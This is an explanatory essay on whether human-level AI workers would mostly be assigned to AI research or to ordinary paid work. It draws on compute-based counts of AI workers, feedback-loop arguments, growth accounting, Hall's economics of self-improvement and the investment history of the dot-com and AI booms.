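# Would human-level AI workers mostly do AI research or ordinary economic work?

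## What the question asks and the terms it needs

An AI worker is one running copy of an AI system that does the cognitive work of one human employee. The leading AI companies are trying to build such systems. If they succeed, whoever owns the chips will have to divide AI workers between AI research and work that customers pay for, such as answering support calls or writing software for a bank, because an hour of chip time used for one can't be used for the other. AI research here means work that improves AI systems themselves through algorithms, training methods, data and experiments. This split would affect how fast AI keeps improving and how soon the rest of the economy grows faster.

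The decision becomes urgent if many AI workers arrive in a short time. One way this could happen is a compute-driven takeoff, a rapid rise in the ability and number of AI systems that comes mainly from more computing power, or compute, rather than from a new insight. People measure compute in chips or in the arithmetic operations that chips perform.

In *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, a 2023 essay from the research group Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett ranked the availability of compute as the most important factor in AI progress. Algorithms have contributed about as much as hardware in several fields, but Barnett tentatively suggested that better algorithms may themselves come from more compute, because researchers need chips to test ideas and some ideas work only at large scale. One commenter replied that a third factor, such as how fast researchers communicate,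 might drive both compute and algorithms. Barnett thought that such a general factor should have sped up other technologies as well.

### From chips to workers

Training an AI system takes far more chips than running one copy of it. According to Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many*, developers typically train a frontier model on tens of thousands of GPUs (the processors that do most AI work), while each running instance needs only a few dozen. When training ends, the owner of those chips can use them to run as many copies of the system as they will hold, so the first human-level AI worker would be one of a great many copies.

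How many? *Counting AGIs*, a long post that collects estimates of this kind, reduces the matter to one division: the compute available, over the compute that one AI worker needs. A worked example takes three inputs, and all three are assumptions. Say that the training run takes 10^27 operations, that it lasts 100 days, and that one AI worker needs 10^15 operations a second. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the chips perform

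10^27 ÷ (8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 1.16 × 10^20 operations a second,

or about 1.2 × 10^20. Divide by 10^15 and the same chips run about 116,000 AI workers. If one worker needs only 10^14 operations a second, they run about 1.2 million. (This supposes that the owner turns every chip over to AI workers, and that the chips run copies as efficiently as they trained the original.)

The size and length of the training run are fairly well supported. The largest run of known size that Epoch AI lists is for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, and the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A hundred days is a common duration. The figure of 10^15 operations a second is much less certain. It comes from a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, in which Joe Carlsmith judged that this would more likely than not be enough to match the human brain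 at its tasks, given the right software.

The same amount of compute can equal very different numbers of workers, depending on how they are counted. Spread over 100 days, 10^27 operations is 10^25 a day. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that OpenAI was using roughly that much to run its models in autumn 2025. On the brain figure, that is about 100,000 workers. Epoch AI preferred to count tokens, the word-pieces that a language model reads and writes. It estimated that GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours produces about 240,000 tokens, so GPT-5 would be equivalent to about 80 million people.

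That assumes a GPT-5 token does as much as a human one, and it may not. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on software work that takes a person an hour, which lowers the estimate to between 2.4 million and 24 million workers. Epoch AI's median estimate was 7 million, about sixty times the brain-based count, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. These estimates cover only the tasks GPT-5 could do, which are not all the tasks a human employee does.

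Other adjustments could raise or lower the estimate of 116,000 AI workers. *Counting AGIs* allows a factor of three because AI can work around the clock, which would raise the estimate to about 350,000. But a system may reach human level only by thinking at great length. If that took a thousand times the assumed compute per worker, the estimate would fall to 116.

The number of copies that the training cluster can run also tends to rise with the size of the training run. Training compute grows with the size of the model multiplied by the amount of training data, whereas the compute for running one copy grows only with the size of the model. Suppose a developer makes the model ten times bigger and trains it on ten times the data. Training then takes a hundred times the compute, but each copy takes only ten times as much to run, so a cluster that can finish the training in the same 100 days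 can run ten times as many copies. A takeoff that depends on large amounts of compute would therefore start with more AI workers on the training cluster than one that began with a shortcut on a few chips. *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* makes this point, but adds that after a small training run, most of the world's chips would still be available for copies if the owner could get them.

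The supply of chips has grown a lot. In October 2026, Jason Li and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI wrote that the current buildout of AI compute could support more AI agents than the US has workers.

### Two feedback loops

AI workers could bring about more AI workers by either of two routes, and the owner's decision affects both.

In the software feedback loop, AI workers improve AI software, and the better software yields more or better AI workers on the same chips. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, says that whether the loop sustains itself depends on whether doubling research effort on algorithms at least doubles their quality when the number of chips stays the same. If so, each doubling of the AI research workforce makes the next one possible, and progress speeds up until it meets some other limit. Otherwise, each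 round brings less improvement than the one before. 80,000 Hours estimates that better algorithms have let a given set of chips run more than three times as many copies of an AI each year. Three years of such progress in a single year would turn 10 million AI workers into 270 million.

In the hardware feedback loop, AI workers raise output by doing work for paying customers, part of that output pays for more chips, and those chips run more AI workers. 80,000 Hours imagines a chip that costs about $2 an hour to run and brings in $20 or even $200 by doing a knowledge worker's job, which would give its owner a reason to buy another. 80,000 Hours considers the evidence for this loop stronger than the evidence for the software loop. The hardware loop is also slower, because it requires making more chips, and a new semiconductor plant takes roughly three years to build.

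An owner who hires out every AI worker to customers can still improve its AI by spending the revenue on compute, which allows bigger training runs as well as more copies of the workers.

### Which work counts as AI research

AI research is a narrower category than it may sound. An AI worker that tests a new training method does AI research. One that looks for a malaria drug does another kind of scientific research, which doesn't improve any AI system. One that designs a chip or plans a data centre's power supply does hardware production, which helps AI progress by adding compute but doesn't change the software. One that handles insurance claims does ordinary economic work. Only the first of these counts towards the research share. When people divide all AI labour into just two parts, AI research and ordinary work, the other three all count as ordinary work.

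Whether work counts as AI research or ordinary economic work depends on its aim, regardless of who pays for it. For example, an AI company might rent a coding agent from a rival to speed up its own experiments. The agent is doing AI research, even though the rival records the rental fee as ordinary revenue.

The boundaries between these terms matter because arguments about one get applied to another. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Barnett dispute forecasts that rest on faster research and development in general, including biology and neuroscience. Even if they are right about the value of biology research, we still wouldn't know what an AI company would do with workers who can improve its own product.

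### A share of what?

"Most AI workers would do AI research" is a claim about the share of workers. People often support or attack it with figures about shares of chips or money, which can differ widely from the share of workers within one company. Suppose a firm has 100 units of compute. It uses 60 for experiments, which are trial runs of new ideas, and 40 to run AI workers. (This split is fairly realistic. Epoch AI estimated that about 44% of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to running models.) Of those 40 units, 10 run AI researchers and 30 run AI workers who serve customers. AI research then occupies 25% of the firm's AI workers and uses 70% of its compute.

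The share of work that goes to AI research can also be measured by spending. If the compute costs $100 million, human researchers cost $20 million, and sales, support and administration cost $80 million, AI research accounts for $90 million of the $200 million total, or 45%. A critic and a defender of the firm could contradict each other using different measures, even though both of their figures are correct.

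The gap can also be large in the other direction. In AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of very rapid AI progress, the leading company uses only 6% of its compute to run about a million copies of a superintelligent system by the end of 2027. The copies automate the company's research, each thinking at 50 times human speed. The research share, s, can mean either the fraction of AI workers that do AI research or the corresponding fraction of the compute that could run them, so any figure for it should be labelled as one or the other.

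The average allocation of AI workers is also a poor guide to where the next one will go. Suppose an owner has 80,000 AI workers serving customers and 20,000 doing research, and new chips make room for another 1,000. The owner might send all 1,000 to research because the customers already have as much help as they will pay for. The research share would then rise only from 20% to 20.8%. Conversely, a company that began as a laboratory, with nearly all its AI workers in research, might rent out each new one. Arguments about incentives mostly concern these new workers, but a claim about what most AI workers do has to count all of them.

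### "Most" and "enough to matter"

A minority of AI workers could transform AI research because so few people do it now. Epoch AI counted roughly 10,000 employees at the frontier AI companies, not all of them researchers. One per cent of its 7 million digital workers would be 70,000, seven times that number, which would leave 99% for ordinary work such as accounting. Progress might not rise anything like eightfold, though, because these workers and the human researchers would compete for the same chips to run experiments. *Counting AGIs* argues that since thousands to tens of thousands of human researchers have produced the present pace of progress, a similar or larger number of human-level AI workers should speed it up substantially. A comparable effect on the wider economy would take far more AI workers. The same post compares adding 100 million, each as productive as a typical American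 employee, to doubling the US workforce.

Barnett's essay shows how much a forecast depends on which threshold the writer has in mind. He calculated in 2023 that all the AI hardware in the world, at about 10^22 operations a second, could sustain at most about 10 million human-equivalent workers. The human labour force is around 3 billion, and he concluded that explosive economic growth within four years was very unlikely. Some readers, including Thomas Larsen and Lukas Finnveden, replied that the threshold to watch was the automation of AI research, which doesn't require a workforce as large as the world's. Both sides could be right, because 10 million workers might be too few to cause explosive growth directly but enough to automate AI research.

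There are two main positions on what most of the workers would do. One is that the great majority would do ordinary economic work. Erdil and Barnett argue in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that an AI system able to do all of a researcher's job could also do most other jobs, and that those jobs are worth much more in total. The other position is that most would do AI research, because an improvement to the software benefits every copy the owner runs, and because AI companies understand this work best and can automate it without asking a regulator or a customer.

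A third position is that research would come first and ordinary work later. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, separated the speed at which AI abilities grow from the speed at which AI changes the economy. A company that can automate its own research may choose to keep improving its systems and put off wide deployment. Once the software feedback loop dies down, the incentive is to deploy, and the economic effect could then come extremely fast. Davidson expected some ordinary work even in the first phase, because a company focused on research would probably still sell some AI labour to raise money, and its competitors might specialise in selling it. On this view, most AI workers could be in research one year and in ordinary jobs a few years later.

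## The case that most AI labour would do ordinary economic work

People who expect most AI workers to do ordinary jobs usually start from how economies have grown in the past. Erdil and Barnett made this case at length in a 2025 essay for Epoch AI. They were arguing against the view that AI will change the economy mainly by speeding up research, which they found, to varying degrees, in statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI. They agree that an AI that automated all research and did nothing else would add at least a few percentage points to yearly growth, but they deny that research would be its most valuable use.

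### Research and past growth

Their main evidence comes from growth accounting, which divides an economy's growth among its causes. In the United States, output per hour of work (labour productivity) grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. About half of this came from capital deepening, or firms giving each worker more equipment. A builder who swaps a shovel for an excavator moves more earth in an hour, even if nobody invented anything that year. Another 0.8 percentage points came from total factor productivity (TFP), which rises when firms get more output from the same labour and equipment.

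Research raises TFP, but so do better management, practice and ideas that firms copy from each other. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that research paid for by private firms contributed about 0.2 percentage points a year to TFP growth. Erdil and Barnett add roughly 0.2 points for public research, because Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) attribute a quarter of TFP growth to it. On these estimates, all research contributed about 0.4 points a year, which is half of TFP growth but only a fifth of labour productivity growth.

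Epoch AI points out that spending follows a similar pattern. The US spends around $5 trillion a year on capital and $1 trillion on private research. Capital deepening explains about 50% of productivity growth and private research about 10%, so both ratios are five to one. This comparison assumes that the returns to extra spending on capital and research diminish equally fast.

Erdil and Barnett put the elasticity of output with respect to labour in general at about 0.6, which means that 1% more labour raises output by about 0.6%. They think this is probably about five times the elasticity for research, which would put research at about 0.12. If AI doubled all labour, output would then rise by about 52% (2^0.6 ≈ 1.52), compared with about 9% if it doubled all research (2^0.12 ≈ 1.09).

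Erdil and Barnett also estimate that the US spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, and they advise automating the work on which the economy spends most. The larger economy could then buy more equipment, and producers could learn from making more of everything. They think growth might reach ten times today's rate or more, mostly without formal research.

Growth accounting could underestimate the contribution of research, because its benefits are hard to trace once they spread beyond the firm that paid for it. Epoch AI addresses this by using estimates from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020), who assume that research causes all growth in total factor productivity. Even these estimates imply that the elasticity of output to research is only about 0.3, half that of labour, so doubling research would raise output by 23%.

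### Who gets the benefit

A firm sets its research budget by how much of the research's value it can keep, not by what the research adds to the whole economy. Epoch AI holds that most of the value of research spills over to people other than the firm that paid for it, which gives firms less reason to put AI systems to work on research.

Suppose a new training method costs an AI company $50 million to find and is worth $200 million to the industry. If employees take the method to rivals, the company might keep only $40 million of that value. Society would gain from the research, but the company would lose $10 million. If it had hired out the same AI workers to a bank, it would have kept everything the bank paid.

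Spillovers matter less when a company can use a discovery on its own chips and keep it secret. Suppose the company spends $10 billion a year on running its models, and the new method cuts this cost by 10%. It saves $1 billion a year for as long as its rivals lack the method. Once they have it, competition will probably push prices down, and customers will get most of the saving. But a lead of only six months would save $500 million, ten times what the method cost to find. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that spillovers discourage AI research less inside a large, secretive company than in general.

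### Which jobs AI could take over first

Erdil and Barnett also expect AI to take over many ordinary jobs before it can do all of a researcher's job, because science takes more than the abstract reasoning that current models do well. They took 14 tasks that medical scientists do, from a US occupational survey called O*NET, and guessed whether abstract reasoning alone, including writing, coding and mathematics, would be enough for each. Six tasks passed, among them writing journal articles and grant applications. Only one of the five most important tasks passed, which was standardising drug dosages and manufacturing methods. The other four included handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples.

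Erdil and Barnett then had GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, sort the tasks of 12 research occupations into those that need only reasoning, those that need complex computer use and those that need physical presence. They report in their Epoch AI essay that much of the work requires either manual work or the ability to manage a long project on a computer. They conclude that by the time AI can do all of this, it will already have automated a large share of more routine jobs.

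Medical scientists are a poor guide to AI research, however. AI experiments are programs that run on chips, so researchers don't have to prepare tissue or operate a spectrometer. Some of the eight tasks that failed, such as planning studies and developing new methods, do have counterparts in AI research. These need an AI that can keep a long project on course, but so does the work of an IT administrator or an accountant. On this evidence, AI research resembles other jobs that people can do remotely. AI might master it at about the same time as those jobs, and before physical work such as stocking a shop's shelves.

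One published response to the essay did not dispute most of the growth accounting but argued that AI research might be automated before other remote work. AI companies know the job well, need no regulator's permission, and have years of internal records to train on. Mistakes also matter less than in many other jobs, because one excellent idea can make up for many bad ones. And since AI researchers earn very high salaries, replacing them could save money even if the first AI workers are expensive to run. One reader of that response objected that researchers try to do things nobody has done before, so an AI would have less relevant training data and no established way to tell whether the work was going well.

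Human-level AI workers can by definition do both AI research and ordinary economic work, so once they exist, the order in which AI learned the two no longer determines which they do. But it still affects how their owner first allocates them. A company that has sold AI labour to banks and hospitals for years will have contracts to honour when its systems can do all of its research.

### Specialising and trading

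In *Self-improving AI*, the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall (2007) predicted that early human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", because automatic programming was then one of the least developed parts of AI. He was wrong about programming, which became one of the first things that language models did well. He also thought that self-improvement would need a whole community of AIs at the level of research scientists, and this idea has held up better.

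In *Singularity, part 3*, a 2009 Foresight Institute post taken from an earlier conference paper, Hall worked out the economics for one human-level AI that wants to become more capable. It can do research on itself, or it can take a job and buy improvements with its salary.

Hall estimated that about 30,000 Americans worked in fields related to cognitive science, and assumed that together they improved AI as fast as Moore's law improved computer chips. If chips double in power every 18 months, that is nearly 60% a year, or about 0.002% a year per person. One AI of human ability would improve itself at the same negligible rate. If it worked as an accountant instead, it could spend its salary each year on hardware that had become almost 60% better.

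Getting better at research wouldn't help this AI much, because other people would be running AIs too, and the products on sale would improve as fast as it did. Hall compared it to someone who makes chips at home, who may get better at it but should keep buying from Intel, which will also improve. He thought the conclusion would hold even if his estimate of the number of researchers was a hundred times too high. In that case, one AI's own research would be worth about 0.2% a year, still far less than the market offers.

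The result changes when there are many AIs. Hall also imagined that all 30,000 researchers built an AI that could do their jobs, then resigned, leaving their jobs to 30,000 copies of it and using their salaries to rent servers for the copies. The servers get cheaper at the rate of Moore's law, and the copies improve their own software at about the same rate. This workforce more than triples every year, and after a decade it is equivalent to about 5 billion people. The Foresight Institute published this as an upper limit, since Hall expected diminishing returns and bottlenecks to slow the growth.

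A compute-driven takeoff looks more like the case of the 30,000 copies than that of the lone accountant. The training cluster in the earlier worked example could run about 116,000 AI workers, nearly four times as many people as in Hall's whole field. If each contributed 0.002% a year, together they would improve AI by about 230% a year, compared with 60% from hiring them out on the market. The 230% is surely too high, because so many researchers would duplicate each other's work and compete for chips. But it would have to be about four times too high before the owner did better by hiring out every AI worker.

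Unlike Hall's accountant, which can buy better technology than it could make, the company with the best AI in the world can't buy a better one. Hall's advice to specialise implies that this company should make the product that others buy, as Intel does. It could still hire out some of its AI workers and spend the money on things that other firms make better, such as chips.

Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014) rates Hall's argument among the more convincing ones against a sudden takeoff by a single AI. It also considers whether being able to copy itself would make an AI different from a person who has to earn a living. The AI might still end up trading, since it could spread very effectively by becoming software that many people want to install.

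### Why better AI might need ordinary work

Even a company that cares only about better technology may have reason to put AI workers into ordinary jobs. Erdil made this argument with Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch AI, in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Besiroglu said that talking about an "intelligence explosion" is like calling the Industrial Revolution a horsepower explosion. Engines became more powerful, but agriculture, transport, law and finance also changed, and growth depended on all of them.

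Erdil gave the example of the light bulb. The basic idea of heating something until it glows is simple, but Thomas Edison spent a long time testing filaments to find one that lasted and gave enough light. Then he had to build power plants and run lines to people's houses, because homes had no electricity. Besiroglu made a similar point about solar panels. Nobody 20 years earlier had a design for the panels of 2025, and engineers developed them partly by making and selling worse ones.

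Deployment also produces data that can improve AI. For example, ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better. In the interview with Patel, Erdil said that AI companies would probably rely more on this kind of feedback in future, when they need to teach skills for which good training data doesn't yet exist. An AI worker processing insurance claims could then earn its owner money while also helping the owner's researchers see which parts of the job AI still does badly.

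Patel asked whether AI could skip the existing economy and build its own in a desert, with robot factories that make more robot factories. Erdil found this much more plausible than rapid progress from software alone. He accepted that the feedback loop could in principle involve much less than the whole world, but making chips takes materials and machines from many places, and he thought copying this supply chain in isolation would be very expensive.

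Erdil and Besiroglu held these views while expecting human-level AI to be far off. Erdil expected AI that could do everything a remote worker does in about 2045, and Besiroglu expected it perhaps five years sooner. When Patel asked what would follow if human-level AI came in 2027, Besiroglu said the probability of a takeoff from software alone would be "quite high". He reasoned that AI would have reached human level without very much compute, so software must have improved a great deal. A takeoff driven by compute would not give the same reason to expect rapid software progress.

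Erdil, Besiroglu and Barnett also have money at stake. They founded Mechanize, a company that builds simulated workplaces in which AI can learn ordinary jobs. Patel told his listeners that he had invested in it. In their launch announcement, which the blogger Zvi quotes in *You Better Mechanize*, the founders bet that automating ordinary labour will account for most of AI's value. The bet suggests that they believe their argument, but it also gives them a reason to promote it.

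### When researchers become cheap

Research contributed only a fifth of past productivity growth. Does it follow that cheap AI researchers would be worth little?

To begin with, the one-fifth figure may be too low. Firms buy more equipment partly because new technology makes the equipment worth buying, so some capital deepening is a result of research. In the standard theory of growth, capital per worker ends up growing as fast as output per worker. If capital has an elasticity of 0.4, the long-run growth rate g of labour productivity satisfies

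g = TFP growth + 0.4g, so g = TFP growth ÷ 0.6.

Research's contribution then rises from 0.4 points to about 0.67, or from 21% to 35% of the 1.9 points of growth, so other causes still account for most of the growth.

The past figures also describe human researchers, who are scarce. A commenter on Epoch AI's essay noted that a scientist takes about 28 years to produce and can think hard for only several hours a day, and that few people can do the job at all. AI workers would remove these limits. The same commenter thought that a company wastes money by paying its researchers to automate one narrow task when they could instead be creating 100,000 artificial researchers, who could then automate 100,000 tasks.

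Another commenter asked whether curing all disease and ageing wouldn't be worth more than automating jobs. One of the two authors replied that technological progress takes more than research. It also takes infrastructure, tools and other people's labour, both to run experiments and to bring the results into use. He said Epoch AI's essay claims that automating research alone would raise output by much less than automating all other labour. This comparison treats the two as alternatives, but an owner could automate AI research first and then use the improved AI to automate everything else, which is what the first commenter had in mind.

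A national average also hides large differences between fields. The economist Benjamin Jones argues that AI's effect on any area of research depends partly on how strongly bottlenecks hold that area back, and that AI can change the return on research spending. A drug trial has to wait for patients to respond, however many AI workers analyse the results, while a test of a new training method has to wait only for chips. Erdil and Barnett think the wait for chips would be serious enough to make a takeoff from software alone unlikely. US growth since 1988 can't show how much AI research would gain from cheap researchers, because AI research was a tiny part of the total for most of that time.

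Bottlenecks limit ordinary automation too. Charles Jones and Tonetti modelled an economy that automates both the production of goods and the search for ideas. Growth accelerates in their model, but output is only 4% higher by 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19% higher by 2060. The gains are small because people still do some of the tasks, which limits how much the automated ones can add to output. If that is right, Erdil and Barnett's tenfold growth is a long way off. However, the model's numbers come from past automation, in which machines took over tasks gradually. A sudden supply of human-level AI workers could automate many of the slow tasks at once.

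AI workers may not always do the work that pays most, either. The published response to the essay argued that competing governments would want them to work on AI, chip design, cyber operations and military technology, because these add more to national power than consumer goods do. To bring this about, a government would need enough control over AI to direct what it works on.

### Where the next AI worker should go

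An owner who can run one more AI worker needs to know whether it would add more value in research or in ordinary work, even if ordinary work is worth far more in total.

The figures from Epoch AI can be used to work it out. Picture an economy with 2,000 ordinary workers and 100 researchers, all on the same pay, so that spending on the two is 20 to 1. Now add 20 workers. If they all do ordinary work, ordinary labour grows by 1% and output by 0.6%. If they all do research, research grows by 20%, and with an elasticity of 0.12 output eventually rises by about 2.2%. The extra workers do almost four times as much good in research, even though labour's elasticity is five times as high, because research is so small to begin with. (Some of the credit belongs to laboratories and equipment. If researchers deserve only half of it, they still come out nearly twice as far ahead.)

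Most of this gain goes to other people, so the owner may not care about it. If the owner kept only a quarter of the gain, it would get about 0.55% of output from the 20 researchers, slightly less than the 0.6% from ordinary work. Spillovers of this size would explain why firms don't already hire more researchers.

The advantage of research also shrinks as researchers are added. Let s be the research share. With these elasticities, output is proportional to s^0.12 × (1 − s)^0.6, and it is highest when

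s = 0.12 ÷ (0.12 + 0.6) = 1/6, or about 17%.

So even an owner that captured the entire benefit of its research would put only one in six AI workers into research. With Bloom and colleagues' higher elasticity of 0.3, it would put in a third. If the owner keeps a quarter of the benefit and the elasticity is 0.12, the best share is just under 5%, about the same as in the imaginary economy of 2,100 workers. This calculation supports Erdil and Barnett's conclusion better than the comparison of totals does, because it allows for the high value of the first researchers and still leaves most workers in ordinary jobs.

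Most AI workers would do research only if the owner's return on research had an elasticity above 0.6. AI research might reach that through the software feedback loop, which the calculation leaves out. Nobody knows how strong that loop is. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives estimates on both sides of the threshold above which software progress would keep speeding itself up.

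Ordinary work employs far more people than AI research, so it can absorb far more AI workers before an additional worker becomes much less valuable. With a labour elasticity of 0.6 and no new equipment, if the world had ten times as much labour as it has now, an additional worker would still produce about 40% of what one produces today.

This assumes that customers can put AI workers to use as soon as there are chips to run them. If a bank needs three years to reorganise its offices around AI, the company that owns the AI workers will have some to spare in the meantime, and could immediately use them in its own research department.

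## What the dot-com boom shows about where investment goes

The dot-com boom of the late 1990s suggests another reason to expect AI workers to do ordinary jobs. The web gave entrepreneurs many new things to sell, and investors hurried to fund online shops and auction sites. One could argue that most investment in those years went to consumer applications of the internet, and little to the technology beneath it, because applications offered quick profits. On this argument, human-level AI would also have many quick and profitable applications, so its owners would put most AI workers into these and only a few into improving AI.

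The premise about the 1990s is mostly wrong, so the dot-com boom supports the conclusion less than it seems to. The conclusion could still be right.

### Where the money went

Telecommunications companies spent nearly $500 billion on networks between 1996 and 2001, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Too Much, Too Soon for Telecom* (2002). That is about $80 billion a year, and the total is roughly twice what the US government had spent on the interstate highway system in 50 years.

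Venture capital funds, which buy stakes in young companies, supplied much of the early money for websites. They invested roughly $100 billion in the US in 2000, the peak of the boom, and about half that in 1999. Even if all of it had gone to consumer websites such as Pets.com, venture funding would have exceeded average annual spending on networks in only one year. Some of it went instead to companies like Juniper Networks, which makes routers (the machines that direct internet traffic). This comparison leaves out the money websites raised by selling shares to the public, but telecom companies sold shares too.

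A lot of other investment fits neither side of the argument. *What investment patterns across equipment and industries tell us*, a study of capital spending, attributes the growth of investment in the late 1990s to computers and software. Firms bought them partly because of the internet and partly to prepare for the year 2000, when old programs that stored years as two digits might fail. A bank that replaced its accounting system in 1998 was neither building a consumer website nor improving the internet. Business investment in information technology grew very fast until 2000 and then plunged in 2001. That led Doms to ask, in *The Boom and Bust in Information Technology Investment*, whether the boom came from faster technological change or too much optimism.

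Since the question is about workers, employment may be a better comparison than money. *Cutting the cord* (Carbone, 2006) reports that US telecom employment grew by 36% between January 1996 and March 2001, or about 6% a year. This shows that the boom drew many workers into the infrastructure that websites relied on, though the growth wasn't mainly in research, because telecom companies also employ the people who lay cables and answer customers' calls.

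Some of this growth had little to do with a choice between applications and infrastructure. In *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003) attribute the telecom boom to changes in technology and regulation. A 1996 US law had opened local telephone markets to competition, which gave new companies a reason to build their own networks. They also note that forecasts for the industry became very uncertain and proved very inaccurate. The study of capital spending likewise attributes the surge of 2000 to communications firms that expected too much profit.

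Applications weren't a reliable way to make quick profits either. Amazon's shares rose 21-fold between the start of 1998 and their peak in 1999, then fell by 92% between 2000 and 2002. Investors put money wherever they expected large profits, including both websites and cables, and they were often wrong about both.

### What counts as the underlying technology

The premise is more plausible if "the technology beneath the internet" means research on networks rather than the networks themselves. Laying more fibre of an existing design expands a network without improving the technology, much as building another data centre adds AI hardware. Developing a better laser or router is closer to AI research.

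Research cost much less than construction. Cisco, then the leading maker of routers, spent about $2.7 billion on research and development in its 2000 financial year. Intel, the leading maker of computer processors, spent about $3.9 billion in 2000. Other companies did research too, but even ten companies with Intel's research budget would have spent only about $39 billion a year, less than half the average annual spending on networks.

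Venture capital figures overstate the importance of applications, because telephone companies paid for most of their cables with revenue and debt. Someone who looked only at venture capital might conclude that investors cared mostly about websites, but total investment shows that they also cared a great deal about infrastructure. Research received a small share of both venture capital and total investment.

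This last finding gives the most support to the view that few AI workers would do research, but consumer applications didn't crowd research out. Research received less money than networks mainly because designing a cable costs less than burying it over long distances. Similarly, AI chips cost far more than the people who write the programs that run on them. Research could therefore receive a small share of spending and still employ a large share of workers.

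A small amount of research also had large effects. In the 1990s, engineers learned to send many colours of light down one fibre at once, each carrying its own stream of data. This multiplied the capacity of a cable without any new digging. AI companies hope for a similar gain from software that gets more work out of the chips they already have.

### How applications and core technology support each other

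Research on general-purpose technologies gives reason to doubt the dot-com argument's assumption that applications and the technology beneath them compete for the same money. In *General Purpose Technologies* (1995), Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg used the term for technologies that many industries use and that keep improving for a long time, such as the steam engine and the semiconductor. Such a technology also makes it worthwhile for its users to invent things of their own. A better chip lets other firms design new products, which increase demand for better chips.

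Each side therefore raises the other's returns, but neither receives the full gain. Suppose a chip designer and a software company could each spend $10 million on an improvement. Either improvement alone would be worth $14 million, but both together would be worth $40 million because the new software works much better on the faster chip. Each company gets half of whatever value they create.

If only the chip designer invests, it gets back $7 million and loses $3 million. If both invest, each gets back $20 million, a profit of $10 million. So each company should invest if it expects the other to, but if they doubt each other, both may do nothing. A single company that owned both businesses wouldn't have this problem, because it would make a profit of $4 million from one improvement and $20 million from both.

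Bresnahan and Trajtenberg found a similar problem among the firms that build applications. Each new application enlarges the market for the core technology, which helps pay for improvements that benefit every other application. A firm deciding whether to build one has no reason to count this benefit to the others. They concluded that both the core technology and its applications would tend to improve too little and too late.

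On this theory, a boom in applications gives people a reason to invest more in the core technology. The history of AI since 2022 fits this well. In *The AI revolution is here. Will the economy survive the transition?*, a written debate with Patel and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, the investor Michael Burry said he was most surprised that ChatGPT had set off the spending boom. He considered the consumer chatbot's uses limited, yet it led to trillions of dollars of spending on chips and buildings. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) also dates the boom from ChatGPT and notes that Nvidia's AI-related sales more than quadrupled in 2023.

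In the 1990s, different companies usually owned the internet's infrastructure and the businesses that relied on it. Amazon needed better networks, but it would have gained little by paying for Cisco's research, because every other online shop could have bought the same routers. Telecom companies built cables that helped Google and Amazon become two of the most valuable companies in the world, but kept little of that value.

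An AI company that sells a coding agent and trains the model inside it is more like the single owner in the example. It benefits from a better model as both its maker and a user, so it should be more willing to pay for research than a website was. But it may not benefit for long. Patel observed in the same debate that leads in AI have been surprisingly short, perhaps because employees change jobs or rivals work out how a product was made.

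The theory implies that spending on applications and spending on the core technology should tend to rise together. The ratio between them could be one to one or a hundred to one, so the theory doesn't determine how many AI workers should work on each.

### The AI boom, layer by layer

Infrastructure has received most of the money in the AI boom too. IEEE ComSoc's *Big tech spending on AI data centers and infrastructure* (2025) reports that large technology companies planned to spend between $364 billion and $400 billion on AI data centres. It also reports that US spending on data-centre infrastructure reached $40.4 billion in the second quarter of 2025, more than four times the $9.5 billion of early 2020.

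Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle account for the great majority of spending on AI infrastructure. Their combined capital spending was $226 billion in 2024, and by their own forecasts it will reach $755 billion in 2026, more than three times as much. (Not all of this is for AI, since Amazon also builds warehouses.)

Developers of AI models have raised large sums, but much less than this. OpenAI announced a funding round of up to $40 billion in March 2025, and Anthropic announced one of $13 billion that September. Companies that build applications on other firms' models have mostly raised even less. One of the best funded, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, raised $2.3 billion in November 2025.

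Adding these amounts together could count the same dollar more than once. Microsoft put more than $13 billion into OpenAI between 2019 and 2023, and OpenAI spent most of it on Microsoft's cloud computing. That money could be counted once as funding for a model developer and again as spending on the data centres it helped pay for.

So investors have again put more into infrastructure than into applications. This doesn't tell us how much they have put into AI research, because the same data centre can answer customers' questions or test new training methods. Fibre was less flexible, since it could carry any website's traffic but couldn't be used to invent better fibre. To find out how much goes to research, we need to know how AI companies divide their compute, which investment totals don't show.

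### From websites to AI workers

Even if consumer websites had received most of the money in the 1990s, AI workers might not follow the same pattern, because the people who built websites couldn't do research on networks. A web designer in 1999 would have needed years of training to work on lasers for optical cables. A human-level AI worker could do either job, so its owner could assign it to whichever adds more value.

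The owner of an AI worker can also move it quickly from customer support to research by giving it different instructions and access to different files. Telecom employment, by contrast, grew by only about 6% a year during one of the biggest investment booms in history, because companies had to find and train people.

This could give research a large share of AI workers even if the owner always serves customers first. Suppose a company has chips for 100,000 AI workers, and customers want 80,000 of them during a 12-hour working day and 30,000 at night. If the rest do research, there are 20,000 AI researchers by day and 70,000 by night, an average of 45% of the AI workers. The surplus at night would be smaller if the company had customers in every time zone or offered a discount for work that can wait.

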